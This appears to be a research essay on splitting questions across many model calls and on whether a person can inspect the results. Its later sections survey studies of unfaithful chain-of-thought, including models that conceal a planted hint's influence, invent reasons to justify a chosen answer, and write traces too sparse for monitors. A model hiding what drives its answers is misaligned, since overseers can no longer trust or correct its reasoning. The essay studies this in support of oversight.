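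If the trend with accuracy holds for reasoning models, they will share a larger part of their errors than earlier models did, but two models could still accept the same false claim less often. Suppose two older models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both accept the same 8.8% of false claims, so each model catches 56% of the other's errors. If two newer models each accept 5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both accept the same 2.6%, but each catches 47% of the other's errors.

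## Whether splitting a question still makes the answer more accurate

One can argue that reasoning models have made decomposition trees pointless, at least for getting better answers. People designed trees to stand in for one mind thinking for a long time, and reasoning models now do that inside a single node. On this view, splitting the question only adds cost and loses context.

For many questions, splitting no longer makes the answer more accurate when a reasoning model is used. It still helps with others, because decomposition trees do more than replace long reasoning and because a reasoning model does not always think for as long as a question requires.

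### The tree as a substitute for long thought

Christiano proposed HCH as a precise way to specify a person's enlightened judgment. He developed it from a thought experiment in which someone spends a few days on a question and can consult an oracle. Other alignment researchers later described HCH as a way to get the benefits of a person thinking for a very long time.

One of their illustrations is a person deciding where to buy a house. Suppose there are 300 possible cities, each with 30 neighborhoods, and 30 features to research in each neighborhood. Answering all 270,000 questions at 15 minutes each would take one person about 34 years of full-time work. With enough copies of that person, each copy could research one feature of one neighborhood. Other copies would combine the reports on each neighborhood, and the copy at the top would choose among the finalists.

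Critics of the comparison pointed out that nobody in HCH thinks for long, so it resembles an endless bureaucracy more than a patient thinker. Researchers who had used the comparison agreed that it was mainly an aid to intuition. Alignment requires only the weaker claim that a large team of non-experts can match an expert, for instance at drafting a contract, and even that holds only if the expert's problem can be split into manageable parts. Every member of such a team could be a reasoning model, so long thought and splitting can be combined.

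The house example also shows three ways a tree can change the answer besides providing thinking time. The copy that examines the last neighborhood starts fresh, without months of notes on the others. No copy has to hold all the reports at once. If one report looks wrong, someone can redo it without repeating the whole search. The inquiries can also run in parallel, but that only saves time.

### When a split pays for itself

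A split creates two new chances to go wrong, because someone has to choose the parts and someone has to combine the answers. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, worked out when the gain outweighs this. Let *u* be the chance that a worker answers the whole question correctly alone, *d* the chance that the split is sound, *m* the chance that the worker above combines correct subanswers correctly, and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> the chances that the parts come back right. If everything has to go right, splitting wins when

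*d* × *m* × *a*<sub>1</sub> × … × *a*<sub>n</sub> > *u*

No factor on the left can exceed 1, so *d* × *m* must be greater than *u*, and every part must be easier for the worker than the whole question.

If a question is split into four equally hard parts, with a 95% chance that the split is sound and a 97% chance that the recombination is, the chance that both are sound is 92%.

| Worker's accuracy alone | Accuracy each part needs for the split to break even |
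|---|---|
| 40% | 81% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.4% |
| 95% | Impossible |

Longer reasoning weakens the case for a tree because it raises *u*, the worker's accuracy when it answers alone, so the parts have to be almost perfect for splitting to help. A better model probably also splits and recombines better, but that helps only a little. Even if splitting and recombining each succeed 99% of the time, each part must be right 99.2% of the time for the tree to match a worker that is 95% accurate alone.

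Splitting a long chain of steps into shorter ones doesn't make the answer more accurate if the worker is equally reliable from start to finish. Suppose a question takes 400 dependent steps, and a worker gets each one right 99.9% of the time and never repairs a mistake. Alone, it succeeds 67% of the time. Four workers who do 100 steps each must still get all 400 right, so they also succeed 67% of the time, and the risks of splitting and recombining lower this to 62%.

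The result changes if reliability falls as the trace grows. Suppose each step is 99.9% reliable for the first hundred steps, then 99.8%, 99.7% and 99.6% reliable in the three hundred-step blocks that follow. The single worker then succeeds 37% of the time, while the four fresh workers still succeed 62% of the time.

Splitting can also make voting more effective. For the worker that is steadily 99.9% reliable, in the pessimistic case of only two candidate answers, voting on the whole question until one answer leads by three votes raises accuracy from 67% to 89% and takes about seven full-length attempts. Voting on each quarter separately makes the parts almost perfect and raises the tree's accuracy to 92%. The votes on the parts use as much work as 3.7 full-length attempts. Voting of either kind helps only if the errors are slips.

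The formula can underestimate a tree's accuracy, because the worker that combines the subanswers may notice that one of them is wrong. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues told this worker to fix any mistakes it found, and it sometimes did. Their method also lets one subquestion refer to another's answer, as in "Reverse the list from part 1", so some subquestions must be answered before others.

One study compared splitting a task with answering it whole, using Llama 3 70B, a non-reasoning model from 2024. To keep the amount of computing similar, the model attempted the whole task several times and the answer was chosen by vote. The first task was to pick out one letter from each word in a list and join the letters. When the prompts contained examples of that task, splitting became more accurate at somewhere between 20 and 50 words. With only general examples, it became more accurate at between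 10 and 20. The second task had dependent parts: replace each word with its length, then reverse the list. Splitting became more accurate there at between 5 and 7 words. A reasoning model would presumably manage longer lists before splitting became worthwhile, but the study did not test one.

### Questions that fit inside one node

The best evidence for the argument against trees comes from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026). They tested four reasoning models on questions that require several linked facts, with the same limit on thinking tokens whether one worker or several answered. In one multi-worker arrangement, a planner split the question into ordered steps, a worker did each step and passed on its result, and a last worker wrote the answer. In another, workers answered separate subquestions in parallel. The table gives average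 accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One worker | Ordered steps | Parallel subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% |

Splitting the question gave more accurate answers only when the limit was 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. Models could stop short of the limit, and a model answering the whole question alone generally used fewer tokens than one that split it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 250 alone and about twice as many when it worked in steps.

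Tran and Kiela also compared which questions each arrangement got right. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single worker, and 72 only when the work was split into steps. In the 124 cases where only the single worker was right, the steps had usually drifted to people and places that had little to do with the question. In 23 of these cases, one worker had produced the right answer but the final worker failed to use it, which is an error of recombination. In the 72 cases where only the split version was right, it had often covered more possibilities.

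Both arrangements failed on 714 of the 1,175 questions, and the right answer hardly ever appeared in the reasoning of either. Missing facts probably caused many of these failures. Splitting a question into smaller nodes does not supply a fact the worker lacks, which may be why it did not help even though the lone worker was wrong more than half the time.

Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that the messages workers pass to each other are derived from the full context, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context does. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela tested them on text that was harder to read. The single worker was still ahead when random tokens replaced 30% of the text, but working in steps was clearly better at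 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic narrowed the single worker's lead but did not reverse it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a similar theorem but notes that it concerns only the information available, and that a model with limited computing power can gain from more calculation on the same information. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether one worker or several will do better with the same amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine studies, mostly of debate and voting. In 123 comparisons, a group of communicating calls had beaten one call that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several independent attempts. A tree that beats one attempt may do so because of the extra attempts, so it is fairer to compare it with a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

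### What a worker loses by not seeing the question

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured directly how much losing context lowers the score. They wrote a four-stage procedure for mathematics problems, in which the first stage lists the quantities in the problem and what must be found, and each later stage works from the previous stage's output. Using the same prompts and model, they compared a version in which only the first stage received the problem with one in which every stage did. The last column below is the score in the third column plus the loss they report.

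| Model | One call | Only first stage sees the problem | Every stage sees the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5% | 15.0% | 55.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 45.0% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 55.5% | 78.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0% | 55.5% | 65.5% |

Most of the accuracy loss came from information the first stage left out. Suppose the problem is "Ana has three times as many stamps as Ben, and together they have 48. How many does Ana have?" If the first stage lists only the quantities, it may write "3 and 48; find Ana's stamps", and later stages cannot recover what the 3 meant. In a three-stage version, telling the first stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7. Extra text alone did not help, since accuracy did not improve when Bu and colleagues showed the later stages the problem with almost every word replaced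 by blanks.

If only one stage can be given the problem again, it should be the one just after the hand-over that loses information. On one set of problems, all seven models did slightly worse when the stage before the loss was given the problem again than when no stage was.

Even with the problem included at every stage, each of the four models in the table did worse than it did in a single call. One worker could handle these problems, so splitting them could help little. A decomposition tree also deliberately withholds the root question from its lower workers, for reasons related to human inspection. Showing every worker the root question improves accuracy but sacrifices part of the tree's purpose.

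### Why a fresh context still helps

The argument against trees assumes that a reasoning model will think for as long as the question needs. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting several unrelated tasks in one prompt. They used only tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts when each task was given alone.

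When a prompt contained *k* tasks, the typical model spent about *k*<sup>−0.54</sup> times as many thinking tokens on each task as it did when the task was alone. For ten tasks that is 29%, although most responses used less than a quarter of the available context. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by about 7 percentage points when ten shared a prompt. If a root question depended on ten such answers, each with an independent 93% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be only 48%.

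The tasks that failed were mostly those that needed long reasoning, while shorter ones usually still got enough reasoning to succeed. Li and colleagues put the demanding tasks in smaller groups and the others together, which cut token use by 43% on average without reducing accuracy. A tree could similarly give separate nodes only to the parts of a question that need long reasoning. But the parts of a real question are usually related, and how they fit together may change how a model divides its reasoning among them.

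A fresh context may also stop a worker from relying on irrelevant information. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One kind received the whole trace so far, and the other received only the part it was working on. Both were almost perfect on traces no longer than those in training. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the network given only the current part was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the network given the whole trace. A network given the whole trace can learn shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems, such as copying a number that usually appears near the answer. The networks had only six layers and learned a single artificial task, so a large reasoning model may be much less prone to this failure.

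### Questions too large for one node

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) is the most informative test of whether splitting helps with questions that one call cannot manage. Its system stores the input as a variable in a Python environment instead of loading it all into the model's context, and gives the root worker only basic facts about the input, such as its length and how it begins. The root worker writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls other workers on the pieces. A loop in this code can start thousands of calls. The code stores their answers in more variables, and the root worker sees only short extracts of anything the code prints. It finishes by putting its answer in a variable named Final.

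Zhang and colleagues also varied the maximum tree depth, which makes it possible to separate the effect of splitting from the effect of having code. At depth 0, the root worker has the programming environment but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can also have environments and make calls. GPT-5 was the root worker, and the calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

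The questions came from four sets. CodeQA has questions about codebases of up to 4.2 million tokens. In BrowseComp-Plus, the answer is scattered across a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying almost every line of a long text and then counting. OOLONG-Pairs requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
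| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| With code, no calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all the gain came from the programming environment. Much of this input does not fit in GPT-5's 272,000-token context window, so GPT-5 alone could not read it all. Once it could search the text with code, it rarely needed help. OpenCode, a coding agent, did about as well with GPT-5 when the input was in a file, scoring 64.0 on CodeQA and 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus.

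Calls to another model mattered when the worker had to understand almost every line. A keyword search can find each line that contains "city", but it can't identify which questions ask for a place. Workers fell back on such keyword rules unless they could call another model to read each line. On OOLONG, using the environment without calls scored slightly lower than using neither (by about four questions out of 50), and adding one level of calls raised the score by 20 points.

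OOLONG-Pairs is the clearest evidence against the claim that long reasoning has made decomposition unnecessary. Its input fills only an eighth of GPT-5's context, so the obstacle is the amount of work. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, too many for any single model call to check in its reasoning. A decomposition tree needs only 1,000 small judgments about the entries, after which a program can check the pairs. Adding code raised the score from 0.1 to 43.9. One level of model calls raised it to 58.0, and two further levels raised it to 76.0. OpenCode, with the input in a file, scored 4.8. The set has only 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

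With three levels of calls, the tree cost an average of $0.39 per OOLONG-Pairs question, less than the $0.69 for code only but more than the $0.16 for GPT-5 alone. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the tree with a vote of the same cost, but voting could hardly improve much on a score of 0.1.

More levels did not help every model. The CodeQA score of Qwen3-Coder, an open programming model, fell from 66.0 without calls to 44.0 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in its code, which each added level of workers can repeat.

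### Later work on recursive models

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction, reports that splitting lowered accuracy on tasks the model could already do well without a tree. On OOLONG questions of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 alone, 60.0 with one level of calls and 55.0 with two. By the break-even formula, splitting can add very little when a worker does so well alone. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 100 alone when asked to find a single phrase in a long text, 85 with one level and 70 with two, and its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one of these runs, it stopped looking for the "magic numbers" in the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

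DeepSeek's score on OOLONG rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level of calls, but this is not good evidence that splitting improves accuracy. Wang found that the model had worked out the answers without any calls, but scored 0 because it wrote explanations instead of using the required format. Each condition had only 20 questions, so the difference between one and two levels may be due to chance.

Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, gave every worker a complete coding agent with files and tools. On 199 OOLONG questions of up to 4 million tokens, this raised GPT-5's score to 81.36%, from 71.75% with Codex. Codex is a coding agent that can already run programs, so splitting should account for more of the gain than it would in a comparison with GPT-5 alone. But the two systems also differ in other ways, and the comparison does not hold cost constant. *Chained Recursive Language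 Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) addresses a different problem: the root worker's own context can fill up. It runs several root workers one after another, each with a fresh context.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect trees to handle longer computations than a single trace can. An ordinary reasoning trace of T steps has to keep all T steps in its context, but a worker that hands off a subquestion receives only the answer, without the working. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that any computation of T steps can be arranged so that each context holds the question and a number of extra tokens proportional to the logarithm of T. Doubling T therefore adds only a fixed number of tokens to each context.

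The theorem guarantees that such a split exists, but a model still has to find it. The tree may also need an enormous number of levels and repeat the same work many times. A tree with a fixed number of levels is in theory no more powerful than one worker that regularly summarizes its notes and deletes the originals. Splitting also doesn't shorten any text that a worker has to read.

In the same paper's experiment with Go on a 4 × 4 board, splitting improved the correctness of the search much more than the correctness of the answer. Small networks had to work out whether the player to move could force a win. When the searches were longer than those in training, the recursive network reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, against 1.0% for a network that wrote one long trace. On positions like those in training, the recursive network gave the right final answer 99.2% of the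 time, against 96.9% for the other network.

### Who chooses the split

Who decides how to divide the work, a person or the model, makes a large difference in these studies. Bu and colleagues wrote their stages by hand, and MAKER's workers received a strategy that solves their puzzle, but in a recursive language model the root worker has to find the split itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made up of linked subproblems. The model answered alone, then as a recursive model that chose its own splits, and then with written hints on how to divide the problem.

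| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Model chooses the split | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All problems | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did much worse when it chose its own splits than when it worked alone, but with hints the same system beat the lone model in every subject. The tree could therefore help in those two subjects, but the model lacked a good way to divide the problem. The large gains in logic and chess may come more from code than from splitting, since a program can keep track of a chessboard. No version with code but without calls was tested, so the two effects can't be separated.

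A split designed by a person is not always better. A person designed the four-stage procedure that lowered gemma-3-12B's accuracy so much, and it looked reasonable. A fixed split also can't adapt to a question its designer did not expect. *LCM* (2026) uses a fixed program to divide and store the text, and reports better results on OOLONG than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This makes the process more predictable but somewhat less flexible.

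Models can learn to split questions better. On OOLONG, adding worked examples to GPT-5's instructions improved both its first split and its final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first split, but a good one still helped. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model acting as a recursive model. Its scores on the four sets of questions rose by a median of 28%. *D-CORE* (2026) trains models to divide requests that involve tools, and describes one case in which splitting a request into three parts cut the reasoning from 1,616 tokens to 799 and produced the right answer.

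Qwen3-8B was trained mainly as the root worker, because answering a subquestion is much like ordinary reasoning, while writing the code that divides a problem is a separate skill. GPT-5's best results also came from using a strong model at the root and a cheaper one below it. When calls to the best model are limited, they are probably most useful at the root.

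## Whether splitting a question still makes the answer easier to check

Researchers wanted decomposition trees to give better answers, and answers whose parts a person could inspect. Early work did not separate these goals, because finer splitting seemed to help with both when workers were weak. Giving a strong worker, such as a reasoning model, a larger question may make the tree more accurate but leave a person less to inspect.

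### One question in twelve nodes and in two

Suppose a town library wants to know whether it would be cheaper to buy a van or to lease one for five years. A tree of twelve small nodes might answer like this, with every figure covering the full five years:

```
Is it cheaper to buy or to lease?    Buy, by $2,500
├── What does buying cost?           $32,000
│   ├── Price of the van?            $34,000
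│   ├── Insurance?                    $6,000
│   ├── Repairs?                      $4,500
│   ├── Registration?                 $1,500
│   └── Resale value?                $14,000
└── What does leasing cost?          $34,500
    ├── Lease payments?              $27,000
    ├── Insurance?                    $6,000
    ├── Charge for extra distance?    $1,000
    └── Fee for returning the van?      $500
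```

If the van will really sell for only $10,000, buying costs $36,000 and the library should lease. An inspector can find such a mistake by comparing the nine estimates with outside sources. The worker who estimated the resale value didn't know that anyone was comparing buying with leasing, so a preference for buying can't have influenced the figure.

Now suppose a reasoning model at the root works out the cost of buying by itself and asks one other worker for the cost of leasing. The inspector sees two questions and two answers, "$34,500" and "Buy, by $2,500". If the resale value appears anywhere, it is in the root worker's trace, perhaps among several abandoned estimates.

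| What the inspector has, apart from the traces | Twelve small nodes | Two large nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with written answers | 12 | 2 |
| Cost figures from below the root | 11 | 1 |
| Parts that someone can redo separately | 12 | 2 |
| Estimates by a worker who knew about the comparison | 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The two-node tree may still be more accurate. In an invented example, each of the two large nodes is right 92% of the time, each of the twelve small nodes is right 97% of the time, and every node in a tree has to be right. The two-node tree then succeeds 85% of the time and the twelve-node tree 69%. If an inspector finds and fixes 90% of the mistakes in small nodes but only half of those in large ones, the twelve-node tree rises to 96% and the two-node tree to 92%. The two-node tree stays ahead only if the inspector fixes more than about 78% of the mistakes in large nodes.

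### People who judged one step of an argument

An inspector may also fail to catch mistakes in small nodes. Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert attacked each step but could use only more quotations.

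The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely that claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. The method accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step.

Ought analyzed 49 arguments, which had about four steps each and an average of 7.5 judgments per step. People who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. It rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, but Ought cared most about not accepting false ones.

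However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results, and other rules did much worse. The choice of rule mattered because judges disagreed widely about the same step. When Ought accepted only claims with a median judgment above 75%, just 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims.

To find out what went wrong, Ought used a more ordinary rule and studied the errors. Nine false claims passed. In eight, the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing, and in eight (mostly the same ones) a step was too complex. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that these adults were immature. Several remarks elsewhere in the review showed that they were older, but the second expert could not fit them into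 a short quotation.

Twelve true claims failed. The experts' mistakes in building the arguments contributed substantially to eight of the failures. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a reviewer conveys a film's quality over a whole paragraph without stating it.

A step can therefore be visible and still be hard to judge. People who see only one step struggle to notice what was left out. The experiment also did not show that finer splitting helps, since Ought could not tell whether arguments with subclaims worked any better than those that went straight from quotations to the main claim.

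### Ought's developers as inspectors

Ought later tried inspection with better-informed inspectors. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how software developers supervised language models' reasoning by checking the output of each step. One task was to identify the placebo used in a medical trial. The first version of the program found the relevant section of the paper in one step and read the answer from it in another. When the answer was wrong, the developer checked both outputs to see whether the model had picked the wrong section or misread the right one. The developer then improved the faulty step, often by splitting it further, and ran the whole program again.

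To make this practical, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, which records every call to the model with its prompt and output and displays the calls as a tree. A developer can open any node or compare all the nodes that did the same job. Correct descriptions of the placebo rose from 25% to 65% on papers that the developers had not used for tuning, so in this case inspection itself improved the answers. But the developers always had the correct answer to compare with, which an inspector facing a new question does not have.

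Reppert and colleagues thought supervising the process was ahead only because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one call. They expected that, without better tools, training on outcomes would perform much better. Their prediction has since proved correct for reasoning models on many questions.

### What separate contexts did for one model in 2023

To learn how a model reached its answer, an inspector needs a written record that is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Nobody can read that reasoning directly from the network, so researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect on the answer.

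*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for an early Anthropic model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote subquestions and answered them in one shared context, or sent each subquestion to a separate call that did not see the original question.

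In one test, researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied much on what it wrote. In another, they added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the remark in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence that a reader could not see.

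| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful on both tests but lowered accuracy by about four points. On the first test, most of the improvement came from the question-and-answer format, and separating the contexts added little. On the second, the format alone made the result worse, and only separation helped, because a worker asked when the band The Shins formed never sees the suggestion and so cannot follow it. Separation did not remove the loss entirely, presumably because the calls that split the question and combined the answers could still see the suggestion.

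A reasoning model that splits a question inside its own trace corresponds to the middle column. Everything in the node can influence every part of the split, even though the parts may look tidy. The effects may differ considerably in size for reasoning models, because they were measured on one model without such training. The first test would also have to be interpreted differently, because a reasoning model may detect the inserted mistake and correct it, which leaves the answer unchanged even though the model relied on its trace.

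### Whether a trace can replace the tree

The case for relying on the trace is that it already contains a decomposition. Given the van question, a reasoning model may well list the costs, estimate each one and add them up in plain language. A forum post from early 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, welcomed reasoning models because people can supervise more of a model's thinking if more of it happens in readable text and less inside the network.

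The post's author also expected reinforcement learning on traces to amount to supervising the process, but later withdrew the claim. Such training usually rewards only the final answer.

By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning often differs from the hidden computation behind its answer, and that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the model in a trustworthy way.

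A further problem is that the steps of a single trace are not separated. In the twelve-node tree, the worker above receives the resale estimate only as a written figure, so the inspector sees everything that came out of that node, whatever happened inside it. In a single trace, a model that already leans toward buying may choose a generous resale value for that reason, without having to write the reason down.

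### Traces that leave out what decided the answer

Models sometimes write reasons to fit an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary questions in two opposite forms. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It usually answered no to the second as well, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. An inspector who read either argument alone might accept it, because the contradiction appears only when the two are compared.

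Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if one form did much worse than the other and the errors matched a general bias toward yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, and 0.37% for DeepSeek's R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84% without reasoning to 0.04% (two pairs) with it. The rate rose slightly with a much larger reasoning budget, because the model made up reasons to answer questions that it had previously declined.

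These low rates are encouraging, but they cover only one fault, and a model can pass the test and still leave other influences on its answer unstated. The two wordings may also have led models to recall different facts, in which case the models were not inventing reasons to fit an answer.

Studies that plant hints in the question give less reassuring results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young tested 12 open models and found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%, with training method predicting a model's score better than size did. Young's paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), describes earlier research in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though with only one kind of hint. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14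 points without changing accuracy. An inspector therefore can't judge how far to trust a worker's traces just from knowing that it is a reasoning model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. A network does too many things at once for a short text to list them all. They gave three small ordinary models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." When a hint changed the answer, the model failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. But in another test, which makes a model unlearn one written step and checks whether its answer changes, over half of the explanations that omitted the hint in some models contained a step that affected the answer.

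They also generated 128 explanations for each question and estimated how often at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one model, the estimate was about 90% with the professor hint. But extra samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question, so a lack of space doesn't seem to fully explain those omissions.

An incomplete trace can leave out whatever decided the answer, so it matters whether an inspector can check the steps without trusting the model's account of itself. If a trace contains a proof and every line follows from the ones before, the conclusion is true even if the model got the idea from a hint. But if it contains an argument that one job applicant is slightly better than another, a reader can find every sentence reasonable and still miss that the model chose based on the order of the names.

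### When the model needs its trace

A model can leave a step out of its trace only if it can do that step without writing it down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested what happens when it can't. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B math problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. METR separately measured whether each model could work out these harder clues without a trace.

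METR accepted a trace if the model admitted using the clue or showed every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model that falsely claims to have dreamed of the number 16 and then adds 7 would pass, because a reader can still follow the calculation. METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that required a trace and found three that plausibly failed this standard.

METR also used another model, o3, to detect from the traces whether each answer relied on a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well when the clue simply gave the answer away, so a trace can be informative even when it is not faithful.

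This is easier than inspecting a tree because the type of fault was known in advance and the fault was common. If only 10 nodes in 1,000 had the fault, a detector this good would find nearly all of them but also flag about 38 sound nodes, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. When a tag attached to the question contained a wrong answer, every model followed it without saying so more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When models had to calculate the hinted answer, the excess was at most 5 points, and those that followed the hint usually wrote out the calculation. Some traces also showed the model working toward the hinted answer. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 settled on answer A and then wrote, "Let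 me reconsider the biology to justify D."

Whether a task needs a reasoning trace depends on the model. Dhoot measured this as a model's accuracy with a trace minus its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most of the models needed a trace to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, fewer tasks require them to write down their reasoning.

The change was especially large in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of how hard a competition mathematics problem the model could solve without a reasoning trace. Astra succeeded about half the time on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. Even half of Astra's figure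 would match the 15-minute limit for Ought's workers. On this kind of problem, Astra may therefore be able to do the work of an entire node without leaving any reasoning for an inspector to read.

Astra also tends to write less when it does reason. OpenAI reports that Astra's traces were substantially less informative to a monitoring model than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because more of them were short or nearly empty. In most tests, the gap closed when Astra wrote as much as Sol. It did not close on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces seemed unrelated to it. This is the same kind of hidden influence that Radhakrishnan and colleagues reduced by using separate contexts. Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, so an inspector should read the answer as well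 as the trace.

Other developers report a similar trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's traces remain readable, and that Anthropic has raised concerns about its own most powerful models.

### Large nodes that someone can still check

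A large node is easiest to check when someone can test its answer without reading the reasoning trace. For example, they can run tests on a program the worker returns, or follow a route on a map to see whether it avoids the roads it must avoid. These checks work however long the model reasoned and whether or not its account of the reasoning is true.

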